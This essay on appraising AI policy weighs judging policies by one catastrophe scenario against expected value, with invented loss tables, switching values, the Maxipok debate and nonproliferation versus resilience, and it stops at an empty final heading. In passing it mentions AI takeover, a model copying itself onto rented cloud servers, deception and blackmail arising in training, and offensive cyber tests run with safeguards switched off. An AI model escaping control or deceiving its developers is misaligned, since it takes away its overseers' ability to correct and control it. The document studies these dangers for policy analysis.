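# When to Judge AI Policy by Its Effect on a Single Catastrophe Scenario

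## What it means to judge an AI policy by one catastrophe

AI policy consists of the laws, rules and public spending through which governments try to influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. A government might license the few companies that train the most powerful models, require companies to publish their safety tests, or pay for defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks. People disagree about how to compare such policies. Some judge each policy only by whether it makes the worst catastrophe less likely or less bad. The catastrophe they have in mind is usually AI systems escaping human control. Others want a policy that does acceptably across many possible futures, including those without a catastrophe. The two approaches can lead to opposite recommendations, so anyone appraising an AI policy needs to know when each is justified.

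### The terms of appraisal

Governments routinely appraise policies, and most of the vocabulary they use also applies to AI. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), which British officials must follow for significant public spending, defines appraisal as assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to meet a government's objectives before it commits to one. These ways are called options, and they always include "business as usual", meaning whatever happens if the government does nothing new, as a benchmark.

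A scenario is a description of how AI and the world might develop, against which officials can assess a policy. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They argue that even a description this short is useful, because an official can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. A threat model is a narrower account of who or what causes a harm, and how. Policy designers use it to decide what the policy must counter. The outcome is what happens under one option in one scenario, measured on some scale of gain or loss.

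Appraisers often use expected value to combine several scenarios into one figure. Suppose a town is considering a flood barrier, and engineers put the chance of a severe flood during the barrier's lifetime at 30%. If the flood comes, the barrier saves £10 million more than it cost. If no flood comes, the town has wasted £2 million. The expected value is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability: (0.3 × £10 million) − (0.7 × £2 million) = £1.6 million. Because the expected value is positive, the town should build the barrier on this measure.

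The engineers can use flood records, but there are no records of AI takeovers. Even for ordinary public projects, the UK government warns that estimating probabilities is "often challenging and subjective". It also tells officials to consider tail risks, which are rare but extremely harmful outcomes such as a pandemic, and notes that the usual ways of stating a range often miss them.

Appraisers sometimes use a single scenario for convenience. British officials test a project that ends before 2040 against one climate future, with 2°C of warming. For a project that runs to 2040 or beyond, they must consider at least two, with 2°C and 4°C. Single-scenario appraisal of AI policy goes further, because it ranks policies only by how they affect the chance of one catastrophe scenario or what happens in it, and that scenario need not be likely.

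### The dangers that recur

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain power over humanity's future and people cannot get it back. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The worry starts with how developers make these systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares training a model to growing something rather than building it, and lists deception and blackmail among the behaviours that training has produced without developers intending them. He rejects the argument that takeover is inevitable but thinks an intelligent, persistent and hard-to-control system is plausible enough to be dangerous. Researchers disagree about how plausible loss-of-control scenarios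 are. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates their plausibility as weak, though it still recommends monitoring as models become more autonomous.

In catastrophic misuse, the AI does what its user wants, and the user wants to build a biological weapon or bring down a power grid. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call harms "catastrophic" if they affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and "existential" if humanity never recovers its full potential. Defences against misuse are often useless against AI takeover. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does little to stop a model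 with goals of its own.

AI could also help a small group seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed other people, above all soldiers, and those people can refuse. A large enough AI workforce would remove the need for them. The research organisation Forethought points out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and that exclusive access to advanced AI could help a group hack military systems, run propaganda and find weak points in a constitution. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours adds in *Extreme power concentration* that such a regime might be very hard to remove, since strikes and uprisings are less effective once machines do the work and the fighting.

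Nobody plans gradual social harm, and it does not happen on one decisive day. Grey and Segerie describe mass unemployment, the slow loss of any shared way to tell true from false, and growing dependence on AI for thinking that people used to do themselves. No single AI system has to malfunction for any of this to happen.

These categories overlap. Grey and Segerie note, for example, that a malicious person could corrupt a model's training and so produce a system with dangerous goals. Each category is also broad. In a pilot study of what governments would need in an AI crisis, Mengesha and colleagues found about as much variation among scenarios of one type as between types. The pilot was small (the team rated 13 of 65 government capabilities, at most twice each), but the finding is a reason to be careful with phrases like "the takeover scenario", which single out one of many possible scenarios.

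### Reasons for looking at one scenario only

One reason to set all the other scenarios aside is the size of the stakes, meaning how much people would lose if a scenario went badly, whatever policy the government had chosen. Human extinction would end every current life and prevent all the lives that might have followed. If those future lives count, a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction could outweigh a very large economic gain. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk*, trace this view to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that people who add up wellbeing across everyone, and who judge gambles by expected value, should make existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Bostrom later turned the idea into a rule of thumb called Maxipok. People who accept this argument still include every scenario in the expected-value sum, but they think one term is so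 large that the rest cannot change the answer.

Another answer, which does not use the sum, is that a government has a duty to guard against the worst case first, even if it is improbable. The reason, as Grey and Segerie give it, is that nobody would be in a position to learn from an existential catastrophe and install better safeguards. The most formal version of this view is maximin, a rule that compares policies by their worst outcomes and ignores probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues include a milder version, "existential-tail insurance", among the strategies they offer governments. It covers the worst case alone, and in their pilot it required a government to be able to contain computing power, models, the deployment of models, and infrastructure.

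The remaining answer is about leverage, which is how much a given effort improves the outcome if a particular scenario is the real one. It comes up mostly among people deciding where to spend their own time or money. Some of them argue for working as if very powerful AI will arrive within a year or two, because so few people are preparing for that. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes this argument but clearly distinguishes a scenario's leverage from its probability. Leverage also differs from stakes, because a scenario can be terrible and still offer no leverage if nothing people do now would change how it ends.

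Advocates often don't distinguish between these answers, but they should be asked which one they mean, because different evidence counts against each. If new research showed that takeover is much less likely than people thought, it would weaken the argument from stakes, which depends on that probability. It wouldn't affect the belief that a government must avoid the worst case whatever the odds. The argument from leverage fails if the proposed effort turns out to make little difference.

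### The concern on the other side

The main worry about judging a policy by a single scenario is that a policy built for one danger can make another worse, and an appraiser who looks at only one scenario will not notice. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* gives an example. Suppose there is a 1% risk that terrorists might use advanced bioweapons to wipe out humanity. The world's governments could remove that risk by forming a strong world government, but it would lock in authoritarian rule and make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. If a surviving, free civilisation has a value of 100, leaving things alone has an expected value of 99 and the world government has a value of 95, but someone who counts only extinction would still have to choose the world government.

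AI policy has similar tensions. Amodei describes several. Taking time to build AI carefully could let authoritarian states overtake democracies, and an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. *Could a company overpower nations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the reverse case. If several AI companies always stayed level, no single company could gather unaccountable power, but the tighter race would leave each of them less time to keep its systems under control.

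These arguments describe what might happen, but they don't measure how large the side effects would be, and sometimes there may be none. 80,000 Hours points out that auditing a model's goals makes it harder for either a human plotter or an AI system to tamper with them, so the same measure reduces the danger of both a takeover and a power grab. The concern is therefore a reason to check each policy for side effects without assuming that it has them.

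### A worked example

The table below compares three policies in three scenarios. All the numbers are fictional and only illustrate how different methods of choosing a policy can lead to different conclusions from the same information.

Under central control, the government licenses a few developers and forbids open release (publishing a model so that anyone can download and run it). Under open access, developers release their models widely, and many people can use them for defence as well as attack. Under staged rules, developers must be transparent and accept monitoring, and the government can tighten the rules later.

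The entries are losses on an arbitrary scale, so a lower number is better. The percentage at the top of each column is the probability of that scenario.

| Policy | AI takeover (10%) | Power seizure (10%) | Ordinary progress (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | 600 | 500 | 60 |
| Open access | 900 | 150 | 10 |
| Staged rules | 700 | 250 | 25 |

"AI takeover" means a future in which AI systems try to take over. They may fail, so the loss can vary with the policy. The figure of 600 is an average over the ways the attempt could go when a few licensed developers run the most powerful systems. "Power seizure" is defined the same way, except that a small group of people makes the attempt. In "ordinary progress" neither attempt occurs, and the losses are the everyday drawbacks of each policy, such as slower research or minor accidents.

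The table also leaves out misuse and gradual social harm, which a real appraisal would have to include. It gives each scenario the same probability under every policy, although a real policy might change the chance of an attempt as well as the damage.

The numbers follow arguments that others have made. Central control does best against takeover because, as 80,000 Hours suggests, developers with fewer competitors feel less pressure to skimp on safety. It does worst against a power seizure because it puts the strongest systems in few hands. Open access has the lowest everyday costs, in line with the research and commercial benefits that Bengio and colleagues attribute to downloadable models, especially for people with few resources. But nobody can recall those models after release, which is a serious drawback. Someone else could reasonably fill in the table differently. *How Could AI Eliminate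 Humanity?* (2026) considers both concentrated access and wide diffusion and concludes that "neither pattern is automatically safe", because the result depends on who holds the powerful to account and whether anyone can contest their decisions.

Staged rules fall between the other two policies in every column. They resemble the "if-then commitments" that Mengesha and colleagues describe, in which a developer or government agrees in advance on the restriction that will follow if a model shows a certain dangerous ability.

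An official who judges these policies by takeover alone compares only the losses in the first column, which are 600 under central control, 700 under staged rules and 900 under open access. The official therefore chooses central control, having used three of the nine losses and none of the probabilities. A colleague who worried only about a power seizure could apply the same method to the next column and get the reverse order, with losses of 150 under open access, 250 under staged rules and 500 under central control.

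## How to test whether one scenario settles the choice

The official who judged the three policies by the takeover scenario alone chose central control. Whether that shortcut was safe depends on how much the policies differ in the other scenarios and how likely those scenarios are. An appraiser can check this by comparing the policies two at a time.

### Weighted differences

The first comparison is between central control and open access. In a takeover attempt, people lose 600 under central control and 900 under open access, so central control is better by 300. The attempt has a probability of only 10%, so it contributes 0.1 × 300 = 30 to the comparison. This is the scenario's weighted difference, which is its probability times the difference between the two policies' outcomes in it. The table below gives the weighted differences for the other scenarios, with a plus sign where central control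 is better and a minus sign where open access is better.

| Scenario | Probability | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | +300 | +30 |
| Power seizure | 10% | −350 | −35 |
| Ordinary progress | 80% | −50 | −40 |
| Total | 100% | | −45 |

The weighted differences add up to 45 in favor of open access, the difference between expected losses of 158 under central control and 113 under open access.

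Takeover has the highest stakes of the three scenarios but the smallest weighted difference, because most of the loss in a takeover attempt happens whichever policy the government picks. A loss that no available policy prevents is no reason to prefer one policy to another. Ordinary progress is the mildest scenario, yet it has the largest weighted difference because it is eight times as likely as either of the others.

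One scenario is sure to settle the ranking of two policies if its weighted difference is larger than the sum of all the others, ignoring signs. Even if every other scenario favours the opposite policy, together they can't cancel the larger difference. Takeover fails this test here, since 30 is less than 35 + 40 = 75.

A scenario can have the largest weighted difference and still not settle the choice. When the official compares open access with staged rules, takeover favours staged rules by 20, power seizure favours open access by 10 and ordinary progress favours open access by 12. The two differences favouring open access add up to 22, so it wins by 2 (113 against 115).

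An official can apply the test without exact figures for every scenario. If the official is confident that the other weighted differences can't add up to more than 20, a takeover difference of 30 settles the choice. The test is easiest to apply when the policies differ little outside the catastrophe. Suppose two versions of a licensing law are identical except that one makes developers rehearse shutting down a dangerous model. If rehearsals are cheap and affect little else, the official can compare the two versions by their effect on takeover alone.

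A scenario can fail the test and still point to the right policy, because the other effects may cancel out or favor the same policy. If they all favor the same policy as the takeover scenario, the official doesn't need probabilities, because that policy does at least as well as the other in every scenario and better in at least one. Decision theorists call this dominance. Baccelli and Hartmann show that two of the axioms in the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility are each equivalent to a dominance condition, so the idea is about as basic as any in the theory of choice. No policy in the invented table dominates another. Central control, for example, is best against takeover but worst in both other scenarios.

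Dominance only works if the choice of policy doesn't change how likely each scenario is. A policy could do slightly better than its rival in every scenario and still be the worse choice if it made takeover attempts much more likely.

### How likely a takeover would have to be

People disagree a great deal about the probability of an AI takeover, so it helps to know how far the 10% could move before the answer changed. A "switching value" is the figure that a key assumption would have to reach for an option to stop being good value. The UK government expects officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an invented project with benefits worth £3.54 million, running costs of £958,000 and an initial investment of £2 million. The investment could rise by 29%, to £2.582 million, before the project began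 to lose money.

The same method gives switch points for the probability of takeover. Keep the probability of a power seizure at 10% and call the probability of takeover *p*. Ordinary progress then has a probability of 0.9 − *p*, and the expected loss under central control is 600*p* + (0.1 × 500) + 60(0.9 − *p*), which simplifies to 104 + 540*p*. The expected loss is 24 + 890*p* under open access and 47.5 + 675*p* under staged rules. Here are the results for several values of *p*:

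| Probability of takeover | Central control | Open access | Staged rules | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 131 | 68.5 | 81.3 | Open access |
| 10% | 158 | 113 | 115 | Open access |
| 20% | 212 | 202 | 182.5 | Staged rules |
| 30% | 266 | 291 | 250 | Staged rules |
| 50% | 374 | 469 | 385 | Central control |

Setting the formulas equal to each other gives the probabilities of takeover at which the best policy changes. Open access is best below about 11%, staged rules are best from there to about 42%, and central control is best above that. Two officials who put the probability at 15% and 40% should both choose staged rules, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement before choosing a policy.

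An official who looks at one scenario at a time would miss this, because staged rules aren't the best policy in any column of the original table. They are the best choice overall for a wide range of probabilities because they are not very bad in any scenario.

Switch points also show which disagreements matter. At 10%, the official is close to the switch point between open access and staged rules, and raising the loss from takeover under open access from 900 to 920 would produce a tie. But choosing wrongly between those two would add only 2 to the expected loss, while choosing central control by mistake would add 45.

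So far the probabilities have been the same under every policy. Supporters of central control might object that the purpose of licensing developers is to make a takeover attempt less likely. Suppose it does, and that the probability of ordinary progress rises by the same amount. If central control halved the probability of takeover, from 10% to 5%, its expected loss would fall from 158 to 131, still worse than open access's 113. It would have to bring the probability below about 1.7% to have a lower expected loss than open access.

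### Bostrom's case for Maxipok

The losses in the invented table are within a factor of 90 of each other. Bostrom's argument for Maxipok, the rule of thumb to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, starts from the claim that in reality one loss is vastly larger than the others. He estimated that the stars in our part of the universe could support around 10²³ human beings, and he counted those future lives as much as present ones.

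He then compared reducing risk with speeding up progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, but most decisions can only speed up or delay a good future by years or decades. Someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of more than 10 million years in return for one percentage point less existential risk. Economic growth and faster cures for disease are also good, but on this view their weighted differences are too small to change the ranking.

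The argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one producing the most wellbeing. The size of the future has much the same effect for people who value knowledge, friendship or beauty instead, so long as they think that more of these things is better and that it doesn't matter when they occur. Bostrom accepted that the conclusion is weaker for people who care only about those now alive. For them, extinction would be a disaster but wouldn't automatically outweigh poverty or disease.

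The UK government's appraisal rules discount effects on life and health by 1.5% a year, so a year of life a century from now counts less than a quarter as much as one today. At that rate, an endless future with a constant population is worth about 67 times as much as one present year. Losing that future would still be a very large loss, but a policy's other effects can outweigh it if the policy changes the probability of that loss only slightly. An official who wants to use Bostrom's argument has to reject the standard discount rate first, and should say so.

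Maxipok is also broader than it sounds, because existential catastrophes include any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, even one that people survive. MacAskill and Assadi's examples are a totalitarian world regime that never ends and an AI that takes over but keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. It isn't obvious how large a loss must be to count as "drastic". Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that it is not completely clear which events count as existential catastrophes, and that even the terminology isn't uniform.

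Because Maxipok covers all existential catastrophes, it doesn't justify judging AI policy by AI takeover alone. Suppose a policy reduces the risk of permanent AI takeover from 3% to 2% but increases the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 1% to 3%. The total risk of existential catastrophe rises from 4% to 5%, so a follower of Maxipok should oppose the policy. Someone who cites Bostrom to defend judging policies by a single scenario has to show that the other existential catastrophes don't change the ranking.

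### Existential impact and trajectory impact

A harder question for Maxipok is what to do about lasting effects that aren't drastic. MacAskill and Assadi separate these from effects on existential risk with a formula:

ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The overall impact of an action x, written ΔEV, is how much it increases expected value compared with a baseline b in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on it. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take the action, and Kx is the expected value of the future if they take it and no existential catastrophe happens. Pb and Kb are the corresponding figures for the baseline. Existential catastrophe has a value of zero on this scale.

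The formula follows from ordinary expected value. The action's expected value is PxKx and the baseline's is PbKb. Subtracting the baseline's value from the action's and regrouping the terms gives the two parts. The first part, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second part, Px(Kx − Kb), is its trajectory impact, which comes from making a surviving civilisation better or worse.

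Existential impact and trajectory impact can conflict. In the world-government example, forming the government removes a 1% extinction risk but reduces the future's value by 5%. If the future is worth 1 under the baseline, then Pb = 0.99, Px = 1, Kb = 1 and Kx = 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. Overall, forming the world government makes things worse by 0.04, but Maxipok includes only the existential impact.

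Maxipok would give the right answer if the extinction risk were high enough. With these numbers, a world government that eliminates the risk breaks even when the risk is 5% and is worth having when it is higher. A world government that only reduces the risk may not be worth having. If it halved a 6% risk, the existential impact would be 0.03 and the trajectory impact would be about −0.049, so people would be better off without it.

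As a rough guide, a policy that removes one percentage point of existential risk is worth a permanent loss of up to 1% of the future's value. Many real policies would reduce the risk by much less, which is a problem for Maxipok. A policy that reduced it by a tenth of a point would do more harm than good if it also made the future permanently 0.2% worse. Defenders of Maxipok need a reason to think that such small, permanent losses don't happen.

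### Dichotomy

One possible reason is Dichotomy, the claim that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. In MacAskill and Assadi's precise version, the probability distribution over the value that civilisation adds to the universe has two narrow peaks, one near zero and one very high. Little probability lies between them, and no action can move the future into that gap.

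If that is true, a world government would either leave the future almost as good as before or ruin it, with no possibility of making it just 5% worse. Ruining it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Maxipok then follows if we add two assumptions that MacAskill and Assadi accept: people can meaningfully change the chance of landing in the bad group, and differences within each group are tiny compared with the gap between them. The best action overall would then be very nearly the best at reducing existential risk.

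MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy. One, suggested by Bostrom, is that any civilisation that becomes good enough will keep improving until it is close to ideal. They compare this to how gravity makes an object that comes close enough to a planet fall into orbit or crash, rather than hang halfway. Similarly, a civilisation that reached 1% of the possible value might be bound to reach 90%.

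One economic reason to expect this is that people's selfish wants tend to run out, while someone who wants to help others can always help more of them. Nobody has much use for a thousandth house, for example. If people in the future are enormously rich, even those who care only a little about doing good might spend nearly all their money on it.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants have no limit. People might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many star systems as they can. Many people might each want to be the richest person alive, which they can't all achieve however much wealth there is. Unselfish people can also be wrong about what is good, and might spend the galaxy's wealth on temples to their god. An immortal dictator might never care about morality, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. It is hard to see what would force all of these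 futures towards the same ideal.

The next argument is that goodness increases with total wellbeing but levels off below some fixed limit. If a hundred billion people were living free, happy and peaceful lives on a restored Earth, few would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests that nothing could be vastly better. Philosophers also like this view because it stops tiny chances of enormous gains from dominating every decision. If the limit is low, most surviving civilisations will get close to it, and extinction is the main danger.

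A ceiling on total value lets one scenario settle the choice only if the ceiling is in a narrow range. It must be low enough for most futures to reach, but high enough that the world isn't already there. If the world were already there, survival would add little. Such a ceiling also has the odd result that what people should do today depends on how happy ancient or alien civilisations were.

Suffering poses a more serious problem for Maxipok. Making a hellish world ten times bigger seems to make it about ten times worse, so there is probably no limit to how bad the future can get. In that case, terrible futures would vary widely in value, and making one less terrible could matter as much as preventing extinction. If value has a low upper limit but no lower limit, the expected value of humanity's survival could even be negative. Someone who accepted that conclusion would want humanity to die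 out, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

The remaining argument assumes that the best way of using resources is far better than almost all others. MacAskill and Assadi call the best possible product "valorium". If pleasure is what matters, for example, valorium might be the computer hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If the argument's assumption is right, a civilisation that makes valorium would have an extremely good future, and any other would achieve almost nothing by comparison.

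The evidence is mixed. In one survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, more than half of the people who compared their two most intense experiences said the top one was at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and pleasure may behave the same way. MacAskill and Assadi also offer a thought experiment. Would you give up ten years as good as the best moments of your life for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years of nothing much? If not, you probably don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best you have had. However, people didn't evolve to be happy, so human experience may be a poor guide to what is possible. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about this claim.

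They do reject one bad argument for it, which is that nearly all likely futures are worthless because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are. That doesn't follow, just as General Motors can make working cars even though nearly all possible arrangements of matter fail to produce one.

### Two problems for all three arguments

Even if one of these defences is right about some civilisations, different groups may control different parts of the future. If some make valorium and others build temples, the total value could be anywhere from almost nothing to the maximum, depending on how much each group controls. Slightly increasing the share held by groups with better values would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

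This objection is strongest if there are only a few groups. With thousands, the good and bad choices might average out to about the same total whatever people do now, and the main goal would again be to survive until resources are divided. So the objection depends partly on how concentrated power will be, which nobody knows.

The other problem is uncertainty about Dichotomy, the claim that the future is worth either 0 or 100. Suppose someone thinks Dichotomy is as likely to be true as false, and that if it's false, the future could be worth anything from 0 to 100. They still give plenty of probability to values in the middle, so they can't ignore modest improvements.

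A defender of Dichotomy could answer that the best futures might be worth far more if Dichotomy is true, say a million instead of 100. That possibility would then dominate the average even if it were unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi respond that there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value between different moral theories. The defender's reasoning also has no stopping point, because anyone who gives extra weight to a theory for making the best futures a thousand times better should give even more weight to one that makes them a hundred thousand times better.

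These arguments are about civilisations that may never exist, so we shouldn't hold any of the conclusions with much confidence. This uncertainty is worse for Maxipok than for its critics, because an appraiser can set modest effects aside only if Dichotomy is very nearly true, and should take them into account if it might well be false.

### Whether smaller effects last

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still accept Maxipok, on the grounds that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. Wars end, dictators die and customs change, so perhaps the effects of everything except an existential catastrophe eventually disappear.

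MacAskill and Assadi point out that if even global dictatorships eventually fade away, then extinction is the only thing worth preventing, and the rule should instead be to maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from humanity survives. An AI that wiped out humanity might go on to build such a civilisation, so this rule would give no reason to work on preventing AI takeover, which is the danger that most people who judge AI policy by a single catastrophe have in mind.

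They also doubt that all other effects fade in the long run. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* sets a demanding standard for an effect that could rival extinction. The effect must not have been inevitable, and it must last about as long as extinction would. Advanced AI could make such an effect possible. For example, a government could order AI systems to enforce a constitution forever, keep copies of them in many places and check each copy against the original. Settling space might have a similar effect if distance makes star systems easy to defend, because whoever arrived first could keep them.

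An effect that starts out temporary can become permanent. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who can hold power for only ten years, uses that time to find a way to stay for another twenty, and by then has AI that makes the regime permanent. They think, though they don't derive this from data, that some permanent settlement of values, institutions or resources this century is at least as likely as extinction. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill says he isn't very confident that such events will happen, only that they are likely enough to be worth influencing.

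In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time wouldn't do so forever, because it would meet competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. He may be right, but a billion years of dictatorship would still be a very large effect. A better reason to doubt that such a dictatorship would last is that AI systems that keep learning could gradually come to understand their instructions differently, even if nobody changed the wording. Nobody has run an institution on AI for long enough to know whether this would happen.

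### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom presented Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and some of its defenders think the argument about Dichotomy misses the point. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, argues that a rule of thumb can't be true or false. It will sometimes give the wrong answer, and people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with alternative rules. A single failure, such as the world government case, therefore proves little.

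Cotton-Barratt also prefers a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suggests that most permanent changes away from the best futures leave civilisation with less than 10% of its potential value. Those changes would count as existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would already cover them. The weaker form is easier to believe than the strict one because it allows exceptions, but an appraiser then has to check whether the policy is one of them.

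MacAskill and Assadi propose a broader target than existential risk. They would target any event in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They suggest, for example, putting expiry dates on major treaties so that countries have to renew them, and keeping any one country or company from dominating advanced AI. Cotton-Barratt objects that they haven't shown that pursuing these aims would work better than following Maxipok. Maxipok also has a diplomatic advantage, because rival governments may be able to agree not to destroy the world even if they could never agree on its permanent values or institutions.

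These are good reasons for using Maxipok to decide which problems deserve attention. They are weaker when an official is comparing two policies and can estimate their other effects, because the official can then calculate the weighted differences instead of using a rule of thumb. But neither method helps if the official can't tell which policy reduces the danger. A reader of Forethought's summary of the argument makes this point about AI. Some people think it is safest to slow AI development down, while others think it is safest to press on, so that careful developers work out how to control AI before reckless ones build something dangerous. Until an official knows which view is right, they can't determine even the sign of the takeover scenario's weighted difference.

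## AI policies that reduce one danger and increase another

An official has to notice that a policy affects a scenario before working out that scenario's weighted difference. To find such effects, the official can write down how the policy is supposed to work, then go through the other dangers in turn: takeover, misuse, power seizure and gradual social harm. For each, the official asks whether the same mechanism would help a dangerous actor or weaken the people who might resist. In the invented table, for example, central control leaves the strongest systems in few hands, which helps against takeover but makes a power seizure worse.

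The official also needs to know how good the evidence for a side effect is. A side effect is observed if it has already happened, modelled if it follows from a formal model with stated assumptions, and argued if people have only given reasons to expect it. An effect that is only argued still deserves some weight, because the catastrophe the policy targets is usually only argued too.

### Nonproliferation and resilience

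Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open release. They are supposed to work because governments can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue against this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to stay under human control. They accept that limiting access might help contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, but they think the more likely dangers come from people using AI for their own ends, and that those dangers grow when a few companies control the technology.

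Restricting the best AI models to a few companies can increase other dangers. It concentrates the market, which gives those companies more power and creates single points of failure. If thousands of products run on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms in the 2000s could spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A government that relies on restricting access may also neglect its other defences, and then be unprepared if someone leaks a model or finds a cheap way to train one. And only researchers inside the permitted companies could study the best models closely enough to find their faults.

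Open release does the reverse. It spreads power, but it could let loose a system nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between the two would work. They also distrust probability estimates for AI catastrophes, so they look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their own view of AI is wrong.

Their answer is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. They sort the possible measures into four groups:

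- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to understand AI, through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government
- preparing for specific harms, through early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI
- spreading AI and control over it, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one

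Narayanan and Kapoor call the measures on institutions, capacity and preparation "no regret" policies because they would help whatever AI turns out to be. Spreading AI more widely is not such a policy, since it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still favor it, but cautiously and while preparing to change course.

A "no regret" measure here is one that makes no danger worse, but it may still not be worth its cost. Suppose the government in the invented table adds a package of preparations to staged rules. The package costs 5 in every scenario and reduces the loss from a takeover attempt or a power seizure by 30. The losses become 675, 225 and 30, and the expected loss falls from 115 to 114. If the package cost 7 instead, the expected loss would rise to 116, and the government should spend the money on something else.

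The plan to change course also works better for some measures than others. A government can merge its regulators again if splitting them turns out badly, but it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Officials should therefore judge open release separately from other ways of spreading control.

In a 2026 follow-up, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation wouldn't buy much time. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, and think governments could preserve it only with ever tighter control over what people publish. They concede that restricting advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They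 suspect governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company.

The case for restriction is that a few months can be valuable if defenders use them well. The gap between open and closed models can also be wider for dangerous abilities than for general ones. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on a test using 41 recent flaws in browser software, while the best closed models averaged 20 out of 41. It got all the way through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models'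 safeguards, so these figures measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

### Who a restriction delays

Restricting a model gains time only if it delays attackers more than defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines this condition mathematically. A foreign intelligence agency that can't buy a model might steal it, train a copy on its answers or use a rival's product, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software have fewer options.

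In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for the withheld model, and defenders take about 1.43 years. The baseline holds each group's rate of success, λ, constant over time, so the probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). The rate is 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, attackers have a 39% chance of still having no substitute, and defenders have a 50% chance.

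Immediate release would give both groups the model at once, raising the chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. Defenders would gain more by this measure, but less skilled attackers would gain the most, because they would otherwise have almost no chance of finding a substitute.

Commey compares four policies: keeping the model under the developer's control, giving it to chosen defenders before everyone else, releasing it with safeguards, and releasing it with very few. Each policy is best for some values of the inputs, and how often each is best depends heavily on the range of values Commey allows. In this model, restriction can therefore hold defenders back more than attackers and still be the right policy.

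Early access gives defenders a head start only if they install their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the public release comes after six months and attackers succeed at Commey's rate, defenders who need three months on average have about a 74% chance of finishing in time. The chance falls to about 32% if they need a year on average. An official who proposes early access should therefore find out how fast hospitals or power companies install updates.

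Defenders have already lost access to AI models in one case. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski say that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost them without warning. Any harm that followed is only argued, since Woodward and Rogoyski don't show that any attack succeeded as a result, and they note that most break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software.

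### Alignment and misuse

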